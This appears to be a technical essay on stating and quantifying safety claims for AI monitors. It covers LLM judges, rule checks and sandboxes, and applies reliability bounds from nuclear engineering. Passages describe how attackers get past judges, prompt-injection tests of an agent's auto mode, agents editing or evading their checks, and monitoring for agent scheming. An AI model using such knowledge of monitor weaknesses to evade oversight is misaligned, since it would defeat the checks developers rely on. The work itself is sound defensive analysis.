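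Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, offer a way to make a claim without knowing it. They had met engineers who wanted to multiply two failure rates and argued that cautious estimates of each would make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had checked whether the caution was large enough. They ask an assessor to state a doubt, d, which is the probability that the two components fail together more often than independence would predict. If they do, the worst possibility is that the weaker component catches nothing that the better one misses. With p_A as the smaller failure rate, the chance that both fail is therefore at most

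(1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × p_A

If one monitor misses 10% of violations and another misses 20%, together they miss 2%, provided their misses are independent. A 10% chance that the misses aren't independent raises the upper limit on the combined miss rate to 2.8%, and a 50% chance raises it to 6%.

There is little evidence on how large the doubt should be. Littlewood and Povyakalo cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on independently written versions of the same program. For 139 of 162 pairs of versions, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that failures were no worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. That may be too low, because a test can fail to detect dependence that exists. The doubt should probably be larger for two LLM judges trained on much the same text than for two programs written by different people.

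Developers can reduce doubt about whether the two monitors fail independently by testing them together. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, each component fails once in 1,000 demands and the initial doubt is 10%, so the limit for the pair is about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the limit falls to about 1 in 50,000. Testing monitors this way would take 2,000 labelled harmful cases. Developers with that many cases could instead count how many get past both monitors. If none do, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15%, which is much weaker but doesn't rely on a judgement about dependence.

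### When one monitor may be perfect

Multiplying the two monitors' numbers is valid if one is a miss rate and the other is the probability that the monitor has any flaw at all. Littlewood and Rushby proved this in 2012, prompted by a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so its target was to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design had no faults. In the early 1990s, assessors had no accepted way to combine a failure rate with such a claim.

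Call the complex component A and the simple one B. Let p_A be A's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For a judge, this is the miss rate. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If both numbers are known, then

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

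The proof has three steps:

- If B is perfect, the pair never fails, so a joint failure requires that B is imperfect and that A fails.
- Nobody knows how often an imperfect B fails, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
- B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, and it is the same whichever demand arrives. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

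The third step does not work for two miss rates. If B missed a command, that suggests the command is hard, which makes it more likely that A missed it too.

A finished program is either flawed or not, but we can still give a probability that it is flawed. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this with two urns. The first contains a ball for every demand the system could meet, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second contains a ball for every program that similar teams might have written for the same task by the same methods, and the ball is black if the program is flawed. Building B amounts to drawing from the second urn, and that draw does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

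### A judge that misses 10% and a rule in 5% doubt

Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of attempts to write outside the project folder, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the folder rule is imperfect. The chance that a random attempt gets past both is at most 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

The developer can claim, with 95% probability, that no forbidden write will ever get through, however many the agent attempts. There is a 5% chance that up to 100 in every 1,000 will, which does not mean that about 5 in every 1,000 will get through. The developer could not claim that every forbidden write will be stopped using the judge alone, because the judge is known to miss some attempts.

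If an attacker finds a way to get every forbidden write past the judge, the judge's term rises from 0.10 to 1 and the limit becomes 1 × 0.05, or 5%, which is the doubt about the rule. This limit holds even if the attacker knows of a flaw in the rule, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect rule fails every time. It does not hold if the attacker can change the rule or switch it off.

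A developer who expects attackers should set the judge's term to 1, even if attack tests gave a lower figure. An attacker who knows a flaw in the rule will send only commands that exploit it, and the judge may miss a larger share of those commands than of the attacks in the tests. The third step of the proof would then fail, because the rule's flaw would affect which commands arrive.

The 5% must cover everything that could stop the rule from working, including a wrong specification or a false assumption behind the proof. Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between 0.01% and 1% is credible for simple, thoroughly verified software, though they note that assessors have little experience estimating such probabilities. A single failure in testing would disprove the claim of perfection, and they would then replace the component and assess the new one from scratch.

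### What the theorem requires of the two monitors

Both monitors must guard the same property. In the example, the 10% must be the judge's miss rate on forbidden writes, not its overall miss rate. The folder rule never blocks the deletion of shared branches, so its probability of being "imperfect" for that harm is 1, and the product equals the judge's miss rate on those deletions.

Each monitor must also be able to block a command on its own. A deny rule in auto mode fits the theorem because any command it doesn't block still goes to the judge, but a narrow allow rule doesn't fit because a matching command never reaches the judge.

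When either of two monitors can block a command, together they raise more false alarms than either does alone. In the worst case, their false alarms never overlap and the two rates add up, so a judge that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands and a rule that wrongly blocks 1% could together block 1.4%.

A rule check can be proven to work as written and still misjudge an event. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which a monitor checked the plausibility of data about the aircraft's motion. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty equipment. The monitor followed this rule exactly, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Because a rule can match the event that matters in some cases and not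 in others, Littlewood and Rushby treat the quality of the match as a question of reliability and exclude it from the probability of perfection.

### When the doubts are correlated

The theorem assumes that both numbers are known, but in practice assessors estimate them, and their doubts about one may be linked to their doubts about the other. If the judge does worse than expected in testing, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood which folders need protection, and would then trust the rule less too. When both numbers might be high for the same reason, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages.

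Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability, C, that some shared fault defeats both components. The chance of a joint failure is then at most

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates if there is no shared fault. A 1% chance that the developer listed the wrong folders for both monitors would raise the limit in the example from 0.5% to about 1.5%, so the shared fault would account for most of the risk. Improving the judge or verifying more of the rule's code could not bring the limit below 1%.

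In an example with numbers like those used for nuclear systems, Littlewood and Rushby take 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complex component and 1 in 100 for imperfection in the simple one. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Their value for C reflects British practice, in which assessors of civil nuclear systems accept no claim below 1 in 100,000 for shared causes.

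Another method needs no estimate of C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the judge misses less than 10% of forbidden writes, and 90% confident that the probability of imperfection is below 5%. The developer can then be at least 85% confident that the chance of a joint failure is below 0.5%, however the two doubts are related.

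Confidence alone that a failure probability is low does not limit the average chance of failure. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands and 95% confident that B's probability of being flawed is below 1%. The average chance of joint failure could still be about 5%, because the assessor has not said how high either probability might be in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that B's probability is at most 10%, the limit drops to about 5 in a million. A developer should therefore state a worst credible value for each number as well as a likely one.

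### Nearly perfect rules

It is hard to become confident through testing that a rule is perfect, because a long run of successes may mean either that the rule has no flaw or that it has one that matters extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues found that, under some limited assumptions about an assessor's prior beliefs, even endless successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection.

They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means that the component's probability of failure is at most some tiny number, ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

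ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect but still fails, and the second is the earlier product. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's theorem.

Zhao and colleagues choose ε so that a quasi-perfect component would probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years, and an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands. With that ε, the limit for the judge and the folder rule rises from 0.5% to only 0.51%. But a widely used coding agent might attempt a million forbidden writes, and a 99% chance of no failure would require an ε of about 1 in 100 million.

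Testing can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but it takes many tests. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with an ε of one in a million, 100,000 demands without failure reduced the upper limit on p_B only from 78% to 74%, while ten million reduced it to 0.01%.

Quasi-perfection is also a claim about a failure rate, so it gives little assurance against an attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in 100 million attempts may be able to trigger it every time. Against attackers, the developer must again rely on the probability that the rule has no flaw.

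### When the rule covers only part of the harm

Most rules cover only some of the harmful things that an agent can do. Ray and Thakkar's method for ordinary programs suggests how to calculate the overall failure rate in this case. If a proof covers all inputs except a share w, then

overall failure rate = w × failure rate within the unproved share

Proving that a program works correctly on most inputs can greatly reduce the testing it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails on at most one in a billion inputs, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but one in 1,000 inputs, they need only about three million, provided they can sample directly from the inputs the proof doesn't cover.

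When a judge is combined with a rule, w is the share of harmful commands that the rule does not cover. Suppose 40% of harmful commands are forbidden writes, which the folder rule blocks, and 60% are other kinds of harm. If the judge misses 17% of all harmful commands, the share missed by both checks may well be higher than 0.60 × 17%, or about 10%. Harms that developers can define exactly are often easy for a judge to recognise too, so its miss rate on the other kinds may well be above 17%. The figures below are invented to show this effect and again include a 5% doubt about the rule.

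| | Forbidden writes | Other harm | All harmful commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful commands | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Missed by the judge alone | 2% | 27% | 17% |
| Upper limit with the rule added | 0.1% | 27% | 16.2% |
| Upper limit if an attacker always defeats the judge | 5% | 100% | 62% |

The rule covers 40% of harmful commands but lowers the overall miss rate by less than one percentage point, because the judge already caught nearly all of the forbidden writes. Without an attacker, a more thorough proof of the rule would barely change the miss rate. Improving the judge on other harm, or extending the rule to cover some of it, would help much more. But when an attacker defeats the judge, only the rule stops any of the harm.

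The judge's test cases should therefore come from the harmful commands that the rule doesn't cover. If these make up 60% of all harmful commands (w = 60%), the judge must miss fewer than about 1.7% of them to keep the overall miss rate below 1%. To show this, it would have to catch 179 out of 179 test cases, compared with 299 out of 299 if there were no rule. If the rule covered 90% of harmful commands, 29 cases without a miss would be enough. These numbers ignore the small remaining doubt about the rule.

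Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly, and they leave adversarially chosen inputs to future work. A developer would have to estimate what share of harmful commands are forbidden writes, and an attacker can change that share. If attackers stop attempting forbidden writes, w, the share of harmful commands that are not forbidden writes, rises to 100%, and the overall miss rate equals the judge's miss rate on the attacks they choose. The rule then no longer lowers the overall miss rate, but it still limits the kinds of damage attackers can do.

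### Contracts between layers

In some systems, several checks must all succeed because each covers a different danger. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that agents need three layers of checks. Their example is a care-home robot whose user asks it to visit three residents and bring water if needed.

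- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot observes its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. For instance, it cancels a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement and force while the robot acts, so that it does not hit anyone.

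Each layer has a probabilistic contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees with a given probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. For example, the operational layer assumes that the plan it receives is authorised.

The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all three do is exactly

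p_U × p_(O given U) × p_(F given U and O)

The second factor is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in cases where the user layer's guarantee held, and the third is the probability that the last guarantee holds in cases where both earlier ones held. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 85.7%. This calculation does not assume that the layers are independent, but a developer has to measure each later layer on cases that the earlier layers handled correctly.

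If the developer knows only the three separate probabilities, the worst case is that the failures never coincide. The chance that all three guarantees hold is then at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

or zero if that is negative. With separate probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this gives 77%.

This system is safe only when all three layers work, so it is safer when their failures overlap. The layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of cases. If the failures never overlap, 23% of cases are unsafe, but if they overlap as much as possible, only 10% are. When a judge and a rule guard the same property, harm occurs only if both fail, so overlap makes the system less safe. A developer therefore has to establish whether the system needs every check to work or only one before deciding which kind of dependence between failures to worry about.

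Bensalem and colleagues make a mistake in another of their formulas. It starts with the worst-case figure and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. They call the result a lower limit on safety, but it is an upper limit, because cases in which all three layers fail belong to all three pairs and the formula counts them too often. With their own inputs, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation gives 82.6%. A developer who used this formula in a safety case would overstate the system's safety.

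The chain-rule calculation should also be exact, but it gives 85.7% rather than 82.6% because the two calculations use inconsistent inputs. The chain-rule values imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, while the other calculation uses 2%. Bensalem and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration, but the discrepancy shows why a developer should estimate all of these quantities from the same set of runs.

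### Whether a single layer can ever suffice

Bensalem and colleagues call any single layer "categorically insufficient" because the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. A system can check authorisation before it observes the world, but it can check current conditions only after observing them, and movement only while moving. They also require authorisation to come before execution because physical actions are generally irreversible. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either break one of these requirements or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside one component.

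This last clause makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since any single component that succeeded would count as three hidden layers. The paper's appendix is more modest than its main text and states that single-layer certification is not logically impossible under every definition. The argument does establish that a check cannot use information that does not exist yet. It also gives a good practical reason to keep the stages separate, since testers can then measure each one's failure rate, but it does not show that a developer needs three separate monitors.

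*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system for coding agents that drops the requirement to authorise commands before they run. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated computing environment), runs the proposed command there once and records its system calls. A single approver then judges the observed effects. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot, which reverses the command's effects inside the container, and gives the agent the reason.

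The test set paired each dangerous task with a safe twin, which had the same request and command but used a harmless tool. Approvers that read only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. CAPER safely completed more of the dangerous tasks than any other approver tested, and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. Predicting the effects without running the command reduced harm but not false alarms.

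These results support Bensalem and colleagues' point that some safety questions need information from a later stage. They also suggest that, when the system can undo a command's effects, one approver can judge authorisation and consequences together after the command has run. Restoring a container cannot recall an email or reverse a robot's collision with a resident, so such actions still need a check before they run.

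## How a safety case should state a claim that rests on a monitor

Tests of a monitor give a developer error rates, but a safety case has to reach a conclusion about harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers need to know what to measure and what threshold matches an acceptable risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through one answer from start to finish in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

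### From red-team effort to expected harm

Their example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. The safeguards include classifiers that check requests and answers, training to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for known weaknesses.

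The argument starts with a red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need the assistant to answer. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many they have fulfilled after each period of work. A separate test estimates how long it takes to get round an account ban, and the developer adds that time. The result is a curve relating the number of harmful requests to the time needed to get them past the safeguards.

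The developer enters the curve into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. In each scenario, the expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change only p(t). Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs 30 days to reach a 10% chance of success. If getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the novice needs 75 days to reach 10%, and many novices will give up before then.

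The table uses invented numbers for ten attempts a year, nine by people who stop after 30 days and one by someone who stops after 75 days.

| Scenario | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 75 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 25% | 1.15 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3% | 10% | 0.37 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.37 − 0.13 = 0.24 successes a year. The developer multiplies this by D and compares the result with T. (The paper's formula for harm without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because it would mean that a protected assistant could never add harm.)

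New attacks appear after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and updates the estimate. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a method that defeats the safeguards on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the assistant's help.

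A coding agent can delete a database with one command, so it allows no such delay. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument suits harms that take days or weeks of interaction, and they leave faster harms as an open problem. They also call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The developer can measure red-team effort, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' persistence. A developer making a claim about a monitor can still follow the same steps by measuring the safeguard, converting the result into expected harm, comparing that with a preset limit and continuing to measure after release.

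### Attaching a probability to the top-level claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how sure a reader should be that a top-level claim is true, and compares the problem to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, people can have 95% confidence in the next one. That figure describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from any probability given in the forecast.

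Barrett, Fox and colleagues assign a probability to each part of an argument and combine them. They tried this on one branch of *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The claim in this branch is that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five, and the system goes offline within one more. For illustration, they gave these three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and gave probabilities to four assumptions that connect the parts.

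If the parts are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the confidence in the whole branch, which is about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here each d is the probability that one part is false. In the example the doubts add up to more than 1, so this method guarantees no confidence. The chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the second method does not assume independence, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that it also does. The second method is therefore safer for monitor claims, whose parts often share a weakness such as the same faulty labels.

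To reach 95% confidence in this branch, each of its seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3% under either method. If the branch had 100 equally doubtful parts, each would need about 99.95%. Every added claim brings some doubt, so a more thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one.

The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini play experts from different fields, who revised their estimates after seeing one another's. The panel gave a 71% probability to one of the template's defeaters, that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. Across ten runs, the standard deviations for the eight defeaters were between 4 and 7 percentage points. The researchers value this repeatability, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The panel did well on 100 general forecasting questions with known outcomes, which is only indirect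 evidence that it can assess a safety argument.

### Whether judged probabilities mean anything

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because numerical ones "cannot currently be evaluated reliably". They thought a number would make the field seem more rigorous than it is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that credible numbers are very hard to get, but found that trying to produce them exposes weak points in an argument. They also report that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

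Feakins and colleagues object, more basically, that most safety cases for frontier AI try to justify a finished system by testing it. They argue that in aerospace an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Developers should identify hazards (potential sources of harm) at the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the risk that remains. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

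For a coding agent, this means asking whether the agent needs access to the production database before measuring how often a judge stops it from deleting the database. Removing access eliminates the hazard, while a better judge only makes the harm rarer. Feakins and colleagues are right about this order. They also doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer to frontier AI, but that doubt applies less to monitors, because a labelled test produces a count that another team can try to reproduce.

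Much of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of probability alike. If a monitor misses 57 of 1,000 attempts, the result supports a miss rate that a second test could contradict. Someone's 80% confidence that the attempts resemble real leaks is a judgement, which may be reasonable but which nobody can check by counting. Multiplying the two produces a number that looks measured but depends partly on judgement. Developers should report them separately, and can use the judged probabilities to decide which doubts to investigate first, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose.

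A developer that doesn't put a number on its confidence can still say where it has doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis of how much confidence DeepMind's claims needed. It recommends that a developer at least identify the parts of its safety case that it considers weakest.

### The fields of a monitor claim

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

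The claim covers a specified model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again. The draft also describes the adversary, which is the agent itself. The agent codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes, but it cannot alter the checking tools.

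The company has yet to gather most of the evidence, and the researchers list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as a defeater. Direct testing could hardly support that figure, since by the rule of three the company would need about 30,000 independent three-month deployments without harm. The draft is more useful as a model of what a claim should specify. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* partly overlaps with it, recommending that developers state the requirement, the threat actors and the assumptions, document the evidence, and reassess safeguards regularly.

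| Field | What the developer should state | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome that counts, defined so that two people would classify cases alike | Published guidance |
| Cases covered | The kinds of action, user and setting, and any that the claim leaves out | Published guidance |
| Versions | The monitor's model and instructions, and the monitored model, its software and its permissions | Published guidance for the monitored system, test evidence for the monitor |
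| Threshold and retries | The score at which the monitor blocks, and how many tries an agent gets | Test evidence |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms, with counts and intervals | Published guidance for both rates, test evidence for the counts |
| Sample and labels | Where the cases came from, how many are independent, who labelled them, and whether the developer tuned the monitor on them | Mostly test evidence |
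| Attacker | The attacker's skill, time and access, or a statement that the claim assumes none | Published guidance |
| Response to an alarm | Who or what responds, how fast, and whether the action has already run | Published guidance |
| Events that void the claim | Changes or discoveries after which the developer must test again | Published guidance |

The threshold and the retry policy belong in the claim because both affect how many harmful actions get through.

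Many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A safety claim about such an application should state how the developer would find out about an update. Claims also do not transfer automatically between companies. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that their robot maker could make little use of Google DeepMind's safety case, partly because it relied on oversight inside Google that a customer does not get with the model.

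The attacker field determines what kind of miss rate the claim needs. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives a limit on failures that holds for every attacker strategy in its model of a conversation. The limit depends on the monitor's worst-case miss rate, its highest chance of passing any dangerous conversation as safe. A labelled test measures an average miss rate, so a developer with only a test result can't use this theorem to make a claim about every attacker.

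### Four weak claims rewritten

**"The monitor prevents data leaks."** Suppose a developer tests a monitor on synthetic attempts to send data out and on ordinary actions, and gets the same results as Anthropic did in March 2026. The other details of this example are invented.

> When judge version 3 checks agent version 7 and blocks at a score of 0.5, it misses between 4.3% and 7.3% of attempts to send customer data or passwords outside the company (95% interval). In testing, it missed 57 of 1,000 independent synthetic attempts, all of which two engineers had confirmed would leak data. It also blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless actions (0.3% to 0.5%). The developer used none of these cases to design the judge. The miss rate applies to a single try. After three blocks in a row, the software stops the agent and calls a person. The claim assumes that nobody is designing leaks to get past the judge.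 It lapses if the developer changes either model, the judge's instructions, the threshold or the agent's permissions, or if someone finds a type of leak that the test did not include.

**"No attack succeeded."** The figures come from Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, and the condition for withdrawal is added.

> Outside testers planted instructions in content that three Claude models read while running in auto mode. They made 720 attempts on each model, ten in each of 72 scenarios, and none caused irreversible harm. If each scenario counts as one case, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attacks is about 4% for each model. The testers tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the judge. The limit applies to the model and the judge together. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the judge, so the test provides almost no evidence about the judge's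 own miss rate. Anthropic will review the claim after any change to the models or the judge, and whenever someone demonstrates a new attack that works in auto mode.

Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode would have triggered the last condition within weeks.

**"We guarantee a miss rate of 1%."** This example is invented and uses the stronger form of threshold calibration.

> At a threshold of 0.2, judge version 3 misses at most 1% of harmful actions like those in its calibration sample, with 95% confidence. The sample contained 299 independent harmful actions from confirmed incidents, and the judge caught them all. The 1% limit is an average over all kinds of harm in the sample, so the judge may miss more than 1% of any one kind. It may also miss more of the harm that nobody noticed and reported. The judge blocks about 3% of harmless actions (300 of 10,000). A blocked action goes to a person,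 and the agent may not retry it. The claim does not cover attackers who adapt to the judge. It lapses if the agent's model, the judge's model or the judge's instructions change, or if a monthly review finds a different mix of harmful actions.

**"Five months of monitoring found no scheming."** OpenAI's published record supports only a narrower statement.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and raised no alert at the highest severity level on a real conversation. The latest version runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, so it can alert people but cannot block an action. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual setups. OpenAI has not established the monitor's miss rate on real traffic, so the lack of such alerts does not put an upper limit on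 how often agents schemed.

A developer who needs an error rate for the safety case has to run another test, because better wording cannot supply one.

### Missed leaks per million actions

To turn the miss rate in the rewritten claim about data leaks into a number of missed leaks, the developer also needs the base rate, which is the share of actions that are attempted leaks. If the base rate is b and the miss rate is m, the expected number of missed leaks per million actions is 1,000,000 × b × m.

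Suppose the developer labels a random sample of 30,000 actions that agents proposed and finds three attempted leaks. That is a rate of 100 per million actions, but with only three cases the 95% interval runs from 21 to 292.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted leaks per million actions | 21 | 100 | 292 |
| Share that the judge misses | 4.3% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| Missed leaks per million actions | 0.9 | 5.7 | 21 |

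The first two rows each carry a 5% doubt, which adds up to at most 10%, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that the true rate is between 0.9 and 21 missed leaks per million actions. If the company had decided in advance to tolerate ten, the best estimate would meet that target, but the evidence would not show that the judge meets it, because the range extends to 21. The judge would also block about 4,000 harmless actions per million.

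Most of the uncertainty comes from the base rate of attempted leaks. The high estimate of that rate is 14 times the low one, while the two miss rates differ by a factor of only 1.7. Testing the judge on thousands more synthetic leaks would therefore barely narrow the range. The developer should instead label more real actions or audit the ones the judge allowed.

The range also assumes that the judge catches real leaks as often as synthetic ones. If it missed 30% of real leaks, which is the upper limit of the miss rate for real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, the top of the range would be 88 per million.

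### A claim for a rule check

A developer might write that the sandbox "stops the agent from changing anything outside the project". A more careful version of this claim would state its assumptions rather than an error rate.

> While the sandbox is running, no command that the agent starts inside it can write to a file outside the project folder, the temporary directory and the folders that the user has added. This holds however the agent or an attacker words the command, and a single forbidden write would disprove it. The claim assumes that the operating system enforces the sandbox correctly, that every shell command starts inside it, that the sandbox follows links to a file's real location before allowing or blocking a write, and that neither the agent nor an attacker can change the settings. It does not cover the agent's built-in editing tools, changes on remote servers or harmful edits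 inside the permitted folders. If the sandbox cannot start, the software refuses to run the command. Any change to the operating system, the sandbox or its settings suspends the claim until the developer rechecks the assumptions.

Claude Code's default settings do not meet these conditions, so a developer who makes this claim about a product should report the share of sessions that met them. If the sandbox was off in 30% of sessions, the claim does not apply to those sessions.

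The developer can also convert this claim into a number of missed harms. Suppose agents attempt 50 forbidden writes per million actions. None get through if the assumptions hold, but up to 50 could if they fail. If the developer assigns a 5% probability to the assumptions failing, the expected number is at most 2.5. The developer should report both outcomes and the 5% probability, not only the expected number.

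### Defeaters for each kind of monitor

These are the main defeaters for a claim about a model-based monitor.

| Defeater | What would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Real cases differ from the test cases | A labelled random sample of real actions, including allowed ones |
| The labels contain the monitor's own mistakes | People who label cases without seeing its verdicts |
| Many test cases are versions of a few scenarios | An interval based on the number of scenarios |
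| The developer tuned the monitor on the test cases | A test on new cases |
| The model or its instructions have changed | A repeat of the test on the current version |
| An attacker looks for inputs that the monitor misses | New attacks that testers develop against the current version |
| A blocked agent tries again | A test that allows as many tries as the product does |
| Nobody acts on the alarm | Practice alarms, with a record of the response |

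For a rule check, the main defeaters concern the fit between the rule and the system around it.

| Defeater | What would help settle it |
|---|---|
| An action avoids the check | A list of every route to the protected resource, with a test of each |
| The rule checks a name that points somewhere else | Tests with links, aliases and alternative spellings |
| Users have switched the rule off or widened it | Records of the settings in real sessions |
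| The agent can edit the rule | Storage that the agent has no permission to change |
| The rule relies on false facts or on a model's wrong labels | Independent sources, and a measured error rate for the labels |
| The rule permits the harm | A comparison with past incidents |
| The product runs different code from the code in the proof | A version check at every release |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues add a defeater that applies to both kinds: a term can change meaning within the argument. For example, "data leak" in the top-level claim might include a password written to a public log, while the test covered only uploads. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add one specific to AI agents, which is that an agent may have written some of the evidence, such as software tests or descriptions of its own changes. Their draft gives this material no weight until someone has checked it independently.

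Under the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues use, every claim above a defeater remains unsupported until the defeater is resolved, even if the safety case lists it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case likewise conclude that a developer cannot accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated. A small doubt can remain if the developer has estimated its effect and a named person has accepted it. Disagreement between two labellers on 1% of cases might be such a doubt, but an attacker whom nobody has tested against would not be if the claim covers attackers.

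### Industrial failure bands

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists the permitted range for the probability of failure on demand at each level. The last column applies the rule for a perfect test score to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Harmful test cases needed without a miss, at 95% confidence |
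|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

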